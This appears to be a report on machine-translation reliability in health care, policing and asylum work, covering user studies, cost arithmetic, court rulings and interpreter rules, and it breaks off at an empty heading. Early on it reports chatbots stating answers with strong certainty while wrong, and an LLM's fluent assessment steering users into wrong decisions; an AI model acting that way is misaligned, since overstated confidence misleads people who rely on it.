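*M-GATE* (2026) found much less favouritism when models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judged sentences that various models had translated into another language and back. After the researchers allowed for differences in quality, only the Google judge clearly favoured its own company's models, and this had little effect on the final scores. Their method could not detect a bias that all three judges shared, such as a preference for the kind of English that language models write.

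A chatbot's confident wording is a poor sign that its answer is correct, especially outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested answers to general questions rather than translations. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Those were the best results in the study. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong in 39% of its confident answers across languages. If a user asks a chatbot "Are you sure this is right?", a firm yes is weak evidence that it is.

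### What people notice without help

In the 2018 pilot *Fluency Over Adequacy*, 89 people read machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after a badly worded passage but recovered after one good passage. A fluent passage with the wrong meaning had no significant effect on trust, even after people had seen the correct version. The researchers didn't check whether readers had noticed the difference in meaning, so the result may reflect inattention rather than misplaced trust. Fluent passages with the wrong meaning made up about 1% of the output in the 2016 competition that supplied the examples.

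*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read four messages from a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the museum, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The second and third translations contained errors. In one message she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation began "Write letters and signs". One picture showed lettering on the floor and the other handwritten sticky notes.

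Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice either kind of error, although anyone who reads English should be able to notice clumsy English. Misleading translations made both of these groups choose the wrong picture more often. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the translation was wrong, so they could not have used it to detect errors.

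Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't speak Spanish often relied on bad translations because they could not evaluate them, not because they were sure the translations were right. The task probably exaggerated this reliance, since visitors had to choose a picture and could not ask anyone for help. After each choice, they learned whether it was correct. Willingness to use the tool again was 2.90 out of 5 among those misled by a translation error, slightly lower than the 3.00 among those who saw an error that did no harm. Clumsy wording reduced willingness a little more, to 2.81, even though it had not affected the choice of picture.

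### Doctors judging Chinese discharge instructions

Mehandru and colleagues tested two aids, a quality estimate and a back-translation, on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors read 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, decided whether to give each translation to a patient, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first judged the sentences unaided, and then 30 saw the quality estimate and 35 saw the back-translation. Bilingual doctors had found 13 of the 28 translations inadequate, a much higher share than in ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen difficult sentences.

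The main measure combined correctness and confidence:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average of ±(confidence ÷ 5)

A right decision counts as positive and a wrong one as negative, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. As a percentage, the score is 100 for someone who is always right and fully confident, and about 0 for someone who guesses.

| Aid | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
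| Quality estimate | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Back-translation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

Only the improvement with quality estimates was statistically significant. All four scores are low, and some of the gain may have come from practice, because every doctor did the unaided round first.

The results were very different for translations that could harm a patient. The table shows how often doctors rightly withheld six of them:

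| What the English said | Risk | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "vasovagal response" caused the fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Don't drink or drive while taking this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

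The doctors seem to have followed the software's quality labels even when the labels were wrong. The three labels were for translations that kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The software gave the worst label to the life-threatening translation, and 80% of doctors withheld that translation. It labelled both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning, and many doctors were willing to hand them over. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, only two got the worst label, and two got the best.

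The labels also suggested more precision than the software had. They came from a score between −1 and 1, and everything from 0.072 to 0.101 counted as keeping "most of the meaning". A tiny change in the score could move a sentence from the worst label to the best.

Doctors who used back-translation caught more of the serious errors but were worse at recognising good translations. Part of the tool's advantage may have come from making doctors more suspicious of every translation, since a doctor who rejected them all would catch every error. In an emergency department, such a doctor might send many patients home with English instructions they can't read. When asked how confident they would be using their tool at work, the quality-estimate group averaged 2.6 out of 5 and the back-translation group 1.6. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two tools. The doctors most wanted a yes or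 no on whether the translation was correct, along with an explanation of where any errors were.

### Sharing Spanish health information

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared four aids for deciding whether a translation is safe to share. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Each person saw 20 translated sentences about COVID-19, half of them safe to share. For each sentence, they decided whether to share it with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or have a bilingual person check it first. They then saw one type of aid and decided again.

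The first group saw highlighted errors, and the second read a short assessment by Llama 3 70B. The third saw a back-translation, and the fourth saw a table of questions and answers made with AskQE.

| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence-weighted before | Confidence-weighted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 15.6 | 23.9 |
| Model's assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 23.2 | 35.3 |
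| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 28.2 | 48.8 |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved decisions. The group that used the question table had the best final results, but it had also started highest. Back-translation improved accuracy slightly more (by 11.3 percentage points, against 10.6 for the question table), and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

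The researchers reported these gains as relative increases. With back-translation, accuracy rose by 18.7% of its starting value, not by 18.7 percentage points. No group judged the sentences twice without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from judging them a second time.

The aids also led people astray. Ki and colleagues counted a switch from a right decision to a wrong one as over-reliance, and keeping a wrong decision despite the aid as under-reliance:

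| Aid | Right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Model's assessment | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The model's assessment caused the most harmful switches, yet people found it as helpful as back-translation and the question table (4.39 out of 5 for each). People seem to believe a fluent explanation, like a fluent translation, whether or not it is right. Back-translation and the question table left users to compare the meanings for themselves. The highlights were the most tiring to use, and one participant called them useless because they didn't explain what the marked Spanish words meant.

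Recognising faulty translations was the hardest part. Without an aid, people held back 50.9% of them, about the same as if they had guessed. With the question table, they held back 68.7%, so they would still have shared almost a third.

The question table also had an advantage in this test. The faulty sentences came from the collection of mostly planted errors that the researchers had used to develop AskQE, and AskQE performed much better on that collection than on natural errors. Spanish is also one of the easiest languages to translate back into English. With Somali, both back-translation and the question table would depend on a second translation that might be as bad as the first.

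### A second translation or a transcript

Intelligence analysts often use machine translation to decide which foreign documents a human should translate. Martindale and Carpuat asked 26 US analysts who knew little or no Persian to pick out relevant comments from Iranian news sites. Twelve analysts saw one neural translation of each comment, and 14 saw two, from systems with different training data. Two neural systems are unlikely to invent the same content, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error. For half of the tasks, all the analysts also saw the output of an older program that translates word by word from dictionaries.

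A second neural translation multiplied the odds of judging relevance correctly by 2.26, and the dictionary version multiplied them by 1.52. For an analyst who is right 75% of the time with one translation, this works out as follows:

| Translations shown | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| One neural | 75% |
| One neural and the dictionary version | 82% |
| Two neural | 87% |
| Two neural and the dictionary version | 84% |

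Showing analysts more text did not always help, perhaps because three versions took longer to compare. The dictionary version helped them identify which group or country a comment was about. Neither addition significantly improved their judgment of whether the comment was favourable or hostile, which a diplomat would most want to know. The researchers therefore advise against reporting from machine translation unless someone who knows the language has checked it.

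With a second neural translation, analysts were more confident, and more confident answers were still more likely to be right, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. But the researchers had deliberately included comments in which the first translation was misleading and another version was adequate, so the benefit may be smaller in everyday work. Two systems can also agree on the same wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. The study used translation systems from before language models became widely available, and it did not establish whether two drafts from one model would work as well, since both might well repeat the same mistake.

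Speech adds another possible source of error, which a transcript can expose. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 45 people listened to French passages and read English translations by the speech program Whisper. A second program then answered a question using the English text. For each sentence, participants could keep the machine's version or give up points for a professional translation. They also lost points if a serious error remained and the second program answered wrongly.

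People with at least intermediate French learned over 16 passages to replace only the sentences that mattered. Those with very little French did not, and bought more and more professional translations to be safe. A transcript of the French helped people understand where the system went wrong, because it showed whether the error began with a misheard word. Highlighting errors improved accuracy but encouraged people to depend on the highlights.

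These highlights were also better than a real product could offer, because the software that made them had access to a correct English version, while a real product would have only the audio and its own translation. A doctor who speaks no Tigrinya couldn't use a Tigrinya transcript, but the patient might be able to read it and spot a misheard word.

Warnings about quality can also change how useful people find a translation. In *Ouvia* (2026), users rated speech translations before and after seeing quality signals. Hindi speakers lowered their ratings by an average of 0.40, more than twice the drop in one group of US speakers, probably because their translations were worse. That response is sensible, but it means accurate warnings would make the difference in service between languages more obvious.

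### What to do with a flag

The experiments used far more faulty translations than most users would meet in a well-resourced language. When faults are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 translated sentences are faulty. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, 135 in all, and misses 10 faults. The chance that a flagged sentence is really faulty is

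P(faulty | flag) = (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

In a language that the software translates badly, the same detector gives very different results:

| | 5% of sentences faulty | 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences flagged | 135 | 450 |
| Flags that are right | 40 (30%) | 400 (89%) |
| Faults missed | 10 | 100 |
| Share of unflagged sentences that are faulty | 1.2% | 18% |

In the first language, most flags are wrong, but few unflagged sentences are faulty. In the second, nearly all flags are right, but almost one in five unflagged sentences is faulty. The real figures for the second language would probably be worse, because detectors work less well in low-resource languages.

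Participants in Ki and colleagues' study would have done worse than this imaginary detector. With the question table, they held back 68.7% of faulty translations and 15.2% of good ones. At those rates, they would hold back 178 of the 1,000 sentences, and only 34 of those would be faulty. People who rarely saw an error might also become less careful and catch even fewer.

A nurse should treat a flag as a reason to check the sentence, not as proof that it is wrong. At the rates above, 13.5% of sentences in the first language get a flag, so a 20-sentence discharge sheet would have at least one about 94% of the time if flags were independent (1 − 0.865²⁰), and stopping every flagged sheet would stop nearly all of them. The nurse should start with sentences about doses, medicines to stop and symptoms that need urgent care. Replacing an ambiguous word may help, for example using "stop taking" instead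 of "hold". An interpreter can settle the rest by phone. The nurse can also ask the patient to show which tablets they will take and when, which tests understanding with much less reliance on the software. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how harmful a delay would be compared with a missed error.

An asylum officer should not count a flagged sentence against the applicant until someone who knows the language has checked it against the original. A contradiction that could decide a claim needs the same check even if the software has not flagged it, because contradictory statements are more likely than others to be mistranslated. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are mistranslated and half of those errors create a contradiction, while 2% of the 950 correctly translated statements contradict something else in the file. Translation errors would then cause 25 of the 44 contradictions.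 If the detector flagged 80% of those 25 and 10% of the other 19, translation errors would still account for about 23% of the unflagged contradictions.

### Warnings in consumer products

In early 2025, Savoldi and colleagues wrote that people often back-translated by hand because translation tools had no built-in function for it. They said it was still an open question how to show uncertainty in an interface. They also cited research in which people disliked having doubtful translations withheld, which suggests that users would rather have a warning and guidance on what to do next.

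No published survey appears to cover which warnings the main translation apps display in late 2026. Google Translate's alternative wordings can show that a phrase has more than one meaning. But they don't indicate how likely the first translation is to be right, and a user who can't read the language may not know which to choose. A general notice like the one on UNCTAD's translated web pages would in effect flag all 1,000 sentences in the base-rate example. It would cover all 50 faults but would not help a nurse or an asylum officer find any of them.

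## Who bears the cost of a mistranslation

A translation program's errors rarely hurt the person who decided to use it. A hospital avoids paying an interpreter, and a police officer avoids waiting for a colleague who speaks Spanish. If the translation is wrong, the patient or suspect bears most of the loss, and may have had no say in the choice.

### The incentive to use the machine

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital can pay an interpreter $100 for a consultation or use a program that costs almost nothing. The program has a 2% chance of making an error that does $50,000 of harm to the patient, and the interpreter makes no such errors. The expected loss from using the program is

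0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

This is ten times the interpreter's fee. But if the hospital would end up paying for only 5% of the harm, its own expected loss is $50, so it saves money by using the machine:

| | Interpreter | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the hospital | $100 | $50 |
| Expected cost to the patient | $0 | $950 |
| Total | $100 | $1,000 |

An interpreter is worth the fee when the expected harm from a mistranslation, meaning its probability multiplied by its size in dollars, is greater than the fee. The hospital saves money by hiring one only when its own share of that expected harm is greater than the fee. If the fee is $100 and the hospital bears 5% of the harm, an expected harm between $100 and $2,000 makes the interpreter worth hiring, but the hospital saves money by not hiring one.

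A hospital could easily end up paying for 5% of the harm. This would happen if a quarter of harmed patients discovered that the translation caused the harm, 40% of those made a claim and half of the claims succeeded (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05).

Interpreters also make mistakes. If an interpreter caused the same harm 0.5% of the time, hiring one would prevent $750 of expected loss instead of $1,000, which is still far more than the fee. The size of the fee matters more, because at the phone and video prices that Singh and colleagues gave, interpreting a 20-minute consultation would cost about $14 to $21, and even a hospital that considered only its own budget would hire the interpreter. If hospitals facing those prices still choose the machine, they may think the risk of harm is below 2%, expect to pay for less than 5% of the harm, or care more about the wait than the fee.

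### Searches agreed to through Google Translate

In US criminal cases, the burden of proof can mean that a mistranslation harms the side that chose the translation tool. Police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution must prove that the consent was voluntary. If it can't, and nothing else legally justifies the search, the court normally excludes what the police found.

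The Kansas case that ProPublica described is *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in June 2018. Trooper Ryan Wolting had stopped Cruz-Zamora at about three in the morning and typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop. He testified that he asked "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the car. Google Translate turns the first version into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translates back as "Can I find the car?", because "buscar" means to look for something. Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah" and "go", and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

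The camera in the patrol car recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nothing recorded what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so nobody could establish which question the "yeah" answered. Cruz-Zamora had been struggling to understand just before he said it, and a professional interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times he said he did not understand. The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific", so these gaps counted against it.

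The government also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. Courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake. The government said the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who spoke no Spanish could not have checked a human interpreter's work either. Judge Carlos Murguia disagreed. He thought an officer might reasonably use the program to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options existed. If he had accepted the argument, the evidence could have been used against Cruz-Zamora despite the translation error.

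The second case, *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021), began with a traffic stop in December 2018. Trooper Jeremy Hoy and the driver, Carmenates, passed a phone running Google Translate back and forth. The program left many of Carmenates' answers untranslated and turned some long ones into nonsense, including "you already see the see a bear for the girl". Hoy had Spanish consent forms in his car but did not use one. When he asked through the program whether he could "see" the luggage, Carmenates said yes and took out a suitcase. Hoy then pointed to a different bag and gestured for him to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana.

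Nine judges of the Pennsylvania Superior Court agreed with the trial judge that the consent was invalid. They criticised Hoy for not using the forms and for choosing the vague word "see", and they inferred from his pointing that he knew about the language barrier. Even a perfect translation of "see" would have been ambiguous, so part of the fault lay in Hoy's English. The trial judge had also considered facts unrelated to translation, including that Hoy never told Carmenates he could refuse and kept him standing in the cold without a jacket. A panel of the same court had found the consent valid in 2020, but the court withdrew that ruling and reheard the case.

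Other courts have admitted evidence from similar searches. In *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (2019), Grosdidier compares the Kansas ruling with a 2017 Texas case, United States v. Salas Antuna. The Texas officer had found the phrase "Puedo buscar" with Google Translate. The judge accepted that the phrase was imprecise but thought the officer could reasonably rely on it. The officer had also asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

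In October 2021, the judge in United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza held that another Pennsylvania driver had not consented to a search requested through Google Translate. The judge called Google Translate a useful tool with "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", according to the legal blog post *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, which reproduces much of the ruling. But police can search a car without consent if they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that the court admitted the fentanyl the officer found because he had several such reasons, including a driving licence that belonged to someone else.

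The most recent ruling also favoured the police. In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), a Kentucky trooper had typed short, direct questions into Google Translate and shown the driver the Spanish. Ceja-Torres nodded when the trooper asked to search the car. He later submitted screenshots in which Google Translate had translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, called this concern hypothetical because nothing showed that the error had occurred at the roadside, where Ceja-Torres had not seemed confused. He had been sentenced to nine years.

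| Case | Consent through Google Translate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna, Texas, 2017 | Officer's reliance on it was reasonable | Admitted |
| Cruz-Zamora, Kansas, 2018 | Invalid | Excluded |
| Ramirez-Mendoza, Pennsylvania, 2021 | Invalid | Admitted on other grounds |
| Carmenates, Pennsylvania, 2021 | Invalid | Excluded |
| Ceja-Torres, Kentucky, 2025 | Valid | Admitted |

The courts disagreed about what to do when nobody could show how good the translation was. The court in Ramirez-Mendoza counted the lack of evidence that it was right against the government, while the court in Ceja-Torres counted the lack of evidence that it was wrong against the driver. The appeal judges in both Carmenates and Ceja-Torres deferred to the trial judge on the facts, so the trial judge's view of the witnesses largely decided who bore the consequences.

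Judges can also struggle to check a translation. The Spanish verb "registrar" means "to register", but it is also an ordinary verb for searching a car or a bag, so the screenshots in Ceja-Torres may have shown correct translations. Google Translate had used the same verb in Ramirez-Mendoza, where the judge held that the government had offered no evidence that the verb meant "to search".

In all five cases the police found drugs. An innocent driver who agrees to a search without understanding the question loses time and privacy, but the search produces no evidence for a court to exclude, so there is usually no ruling.

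### A greeting and a questionnaire

The rule on excluding evidence did not help the Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested over a Facebook greeting in 2017, because his case never reached trial. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, reports that he was a construction worker in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, holding a coffee and a cigarette. Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to the Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the police took the picture and caption together as a threat.

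The officers discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him. According to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and the police would neither confirm nor deny this. If Haaretz was right, the police saved a colleague a few minutes of work, while the man was detained for a time. Magid's report mentions no compensation.

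An institution can also leave the translation to the person affected. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, collects news reports of machine translation in public services. One report, from February 2023, describes a Home Office questionnaire of more than 50 questions that asylum seekers had to complete in English. The Home Office suggested online translation tools for those who could not, and warned that it might treat a claim as withdrawn if the applicant did not return the form within 20 working days. This saved the government the cost of translating the answers, but applicants risked having an official disbelieve them because of a translation error.

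### Liability for medical harm

A patient who wants compensation for a harmful translation generally has to show that the hospital or doctor fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused the harm. Both can be hard to prove, especially if a phone app translated the conversation and kept no record.

A claim against the software company is even less likely to succeed. Wang writes that responsibility for the consequences of AI translation is "not specified" and that the developers have issued disclaimers. In such disclaimers, companies usually decline to guarantee accuracy and limit what a user can recover. The disclaimers may not bind a patient who never agreed to them, but they make it harder for a hospital that has paid compensation to recover the money from the company.

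Biel (2026) notes in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* that legal translators in many countries bear professional and sometimes legal responsibility for their work, through certification, legislation or codes of ethics. The rules on liability for professional services that use AI are still emerging. An institution that replaces a certified translator with translation software therefore loses someone who could be held responsible for errors.

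Wang describes the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old in England whose mother spoke limited English. A doctor admitted using Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to tell the family to take Awaab to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The coroner said the family should have received clear instructions through "an appropriate translator". But the coroner attributed the death to mould in the family's home, and Wang does not report that Google Translate mistranslated the message. Coroners establish how someone died, but they do not decide who must pay damages.

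Wang also cites a BBC finding that interpreting problems contributed to at least 80 cases in England between 2018 and 2022 in which babies died or suffered serious brain injuries. That count covers interpreting problems in general, so it doesn't measure the harm from machine translation. Neither example shows whether a malpractice judgment has ever depended on a machine translation.

### What professionals think of the tools

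The staff who use translation software mostly like it. Vieira's *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (2024), the British survey that Carpuat and colleagues cite, found that a third of 2,520 professionals had used machine translation at work. That figure is a minimum, because almost 40% first said they had, but some did not complete the second questionnaire, and Vieira excluded others whose answers were unclear, many of whom may have meant human interpreters. The published percentages imply that about 30% of the 247 respondents in legal services and about 55% of the 103 in the police were confirmed users.

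Of the confirmed users of machine translation, 68% typically decided for themselves to use it, and 72% said their workplace training had never mentioned it. They most often needed translations between English and Polish, although few of them knew Polish.

İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026), in *Automatic translation in public services*, put an adapted version of the questionnaire to Finnish public employees in autumn 2025. Of the 449 who took part, 82% had used machine translation to overcome a language barrier at work. The table compares the users in the two surveys:

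| Users who | UK, early 2024 | Finland, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used it at least weekly | 18% | 51% |
| Had used a chatbot to translate | 10% | 52% |
| Remembered it coming up in training | 11% | 42% |
| Felt at least somewhat confident using it | 89% | 95% |
| Thought the risks outweighed the benefits | 11% | 11% |

The increase in chatbot use is probably real, but the surveys reached different kinds of people. Most of the British respondents worked in health and social care. The Finnish researchers recruited through contacts and mailing requests, and reached many police officers but few health workers. The Finnish respondents also often translated between languages they knew, such as Finnish and English, so they could catch errors themselves.

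Some respondents could not check the translations themselves. About 26 people listed translation from Finnish into Arabic, but only eight respondents said they knew any Arabic. A police officer who cannot read Arabic and never hears what happened afterwards will count a misleading translation as a success. The satisfaction ratings may be fair for simple tasks such as giving directions, but neither survey included the patients, suspects or applicants with whom the respondents were communicating.

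İlkılıç and colleagues cite a 2020 literature review that found less awareness of the implications of machine translation in law than in health care. Another review they cite found that a large majority of the NHS's uses of these tools lack policies, risk assessments or clear lines of accountability.

Professional legal translators use machine translation heavily too, but they can read both languages. Biel cites a 2023 survey of 474 people at 24 institutions in which about 80% used neural machine translation for legal texts. They generally treat its output as a suggestion to edit.

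Public tools can also expose private information. In the British survey, 58% of users had translated on a personal device. Biel recalls a 2017 case in which the Norwegian oil company Statoil used a free online translator, and its contracts, passwords and dismissal letters became searchable on Google. The letters named employees who had not chosen the translator.

### The burden by language

Error rates differ greatly between languages, so an average risk can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients who need translation. Ninety-five speak a language in which the program has a 1% chance of causing the $50,000 harm, and the other five speak one in which the chance is 20%.

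| | Common language | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 95 | 5 |
| Expected loss per patient | $500 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss for the group | $47,500 | $50,000 |
| Hospital's share per patient (5%) | $25 | $500 |

The average risk is just under 2%, about the same as in the first example, but five patients bear more than half of the expected loss. A hospital that knew the separate risks would hire a $100 interpreter for each of those five out of self-interest, since its own expected cost per patient would otherwise be $500. If it looked only at the average, it would use the machine for everyone.

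The large gap is invented, but the Seattle results for Spanish and Somali and the Belgian results for Tigrinya make a similar gap plausible. Even a hospital that knows about the gap may not find an interpreter for the rarer language.

### What translators and interpreters lose

Translators also bear a cost when clients switch to machines, even if every machine translation is correct. Biel reports, from the 2026 European Language Industry Survey, that demand for conventional translation is falling as clients use unedited machine output for routine texts. Clients who still want a person often pay less for someone to correct the machine's version quickly, but expect the quality of a human translation. The corrector may still be responsible for any remaining errors.

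Legal translators have probably felt this pressure less than others. Biel also warns against blaming AI for every lost job. Some reports attributed the 17% fall in the European Commission's translation staff to automation, but she points to other causes such as outsourcing.

These losses could eventually affect patients and asylum applicants too. If translators and interpreters of a rare language leave the profession because they can't get enough routine work, a hospital may be unable to find one for a difficult case.

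### When the alternative is no help

All these calculations assume that an interpreter is available. A nurse in Vieira's survey said that professional interpreters had to be booked and "rarely match the times" when staff needed them. The Linguist, a magazine for language professionals, describes emergency call handlers who used machine translation while waiting a few minutes for an interpreter, to tell callers that one would soon be on the line.

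Suppose no interpreter is available for the patient in the first example, and the chance of the $50,000 harm is 10% without any translation. The patient's expected loss is then $5,000 without translation and $1,000 with the machine. The machine is still risky, but refusing to use it would raise the patient's expected loss by $4,000.

The police can also lose evidence by refusing help with interpretation. In *State v. Arce* (Osowik, 2025), a driver in Ohio repeatedly held out his phone so that the person on the line could interpret. The officer declined each time and relied on the driver's answer in English, "No problem", before finding cocaine and $18,000 in cash. The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence because the record did not show that he had understood her, though one judge called it a close case.

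A rule that made hospitals pay only for harm from machine translation could therefore hurt the patients it was meant to protect. If no interpreter were available, a hospital fully liable for its program's errors would expect to pay $1,000 if it used the program. If it owed nothing for leaving the patient without a translation, it would save money by offering none, and the patient's expected loss would be $5,000.

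## Whether human interpreters should be required

A government can require institutions to use human interpreters instead of making them pay for a program's errors. US health law requires human interpreters for conversations. It allows machine translation of written text but requires a person to check the result when a mistake could matter.

### The US health-care rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new regulation under it that covers almost every hospital, clinic and insurer. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, explains the language rules.

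A hospital must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge for conversations. The interpreter may work by phone or video, but must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages. The hospital may use machine translation for texts, but a qualified human translator must review the translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The instruction "Hold the kidney medicine" meets at least the last two conditions. A notice about visiting hours may meet none. The office advises hospitals to warn patients that unreviewed translations may contain errors.

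In an emergency, a paramedic may use machine translation while someone looks for an interpreter. A translator must then check the translation as soon as practical, which is hard if the app kept no record.

It is less clear whether the review rule covers speech apps. In its letter, the office defines machine translation as "text based". *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), an explainer from an advocacy group, also includes speech-based translation. The regulation's definition covers text-based translation that may have audio input or output. That fits an app that turns speech into text, translates the text and reads it aloud, but perhaps not a newer model that translates speech directly into speech. The answer may matter little in practice, because nobody can review a spoken sentence before the patient hears it, and the hospital has to offer an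 interpreter for the conversation anyway.

The language rules have survived several changes to civil rights law. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would still enforce the regulation's national origin protections, which include the language rules. The government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, showed that the section on language was still in force on 20 July 2026.

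A few days later, on 23 July, HHS announced that it would enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Title VI applies to anyone who takes federal money, and HHS had also used it to prohibit disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group whether or not anyone intended it. If a hospital uses one app for every patient, for example, its Somali speakers may get far worse translations than its Spanish speakers. The Justice Department had already stopped prohibiting disparate impact in its own Title VI rules in December 2025, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

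LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, points out that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. The duty to have machine translations reviewed remains, because it comes from Section 1557 and doesn't depend on intent.

### English as the official language

In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order in which President Clinton had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In July the Justice Department issued guidance on carrying out the new order. *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order* gives the aim as minimising "non-essential multilingual services" and putting the money towards English teaching and assimilation.

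The department also encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*. The department's memo did not mention human review, although the government's guide to translation technology tells agencies to have a competent human translator check every translation.

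The memo was addressed to federal agencies, not to the hospitals and other organisations they fund, so it didn't change a hospital's duties under Section 1557. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) describes two further points that could matter more in the long run. The department recommended that agencies label the English version of any translated text as the authoritative one, which leaves readers of a wrong translation to bear the consequences. It also argued that Title VI protects people's national origin but not their language. If HHS agreed, it would have a reason to repeal the language rules under Section 1557.

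### Courts and asylum authorities

Courts mostly still use human interpreters. Under the Court Interpreters Act of 1978, US federal judges must use a certified interpreter in criminal cases and in civil cases the government brings. If no certified interpreter is reasonably available, they may use another qualified one. The immigration courts, which are separate, have warned their judges since 2023 that machine translation is not accurate enough for sworn statements.

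In the British asylum tribunal, a witness who does not understand English can give a written statement in English. Good's *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures* (2025) reports that, under a direction in force since November 2024, an interpreter must first read the statement back to the witness, and both must sign a declaration that this happened. An app could read the statement aloud, but it could not meet the requirement for an interpreter's signature.

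The EU's Asylum Procedure Regulation began to apply in June 2026. It requires member states to provide an interpreter at public expense for registering a claim and for the interview, whenever the applicant and the officials could not otherwise communicate properly. States must also make an audio recording of the interview, so that someone can check the interpreting later. The directive it replaced required states to select an interpreter "able to ensure appropriate communication", and Good asks how anyone is to judge whether an interpreter meets that standard.

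Under the EU's AI Act, software that helps officials examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence, is classed as high-risk and must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. But a program that only does preparatory work can fall outside this class, and the act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. That exception is easy to defend for a utility bill but not for an interview, because officials test the translated statement for contradictions. The EU planned to apply the high-risk requirements from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

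### Arguments for a requirement

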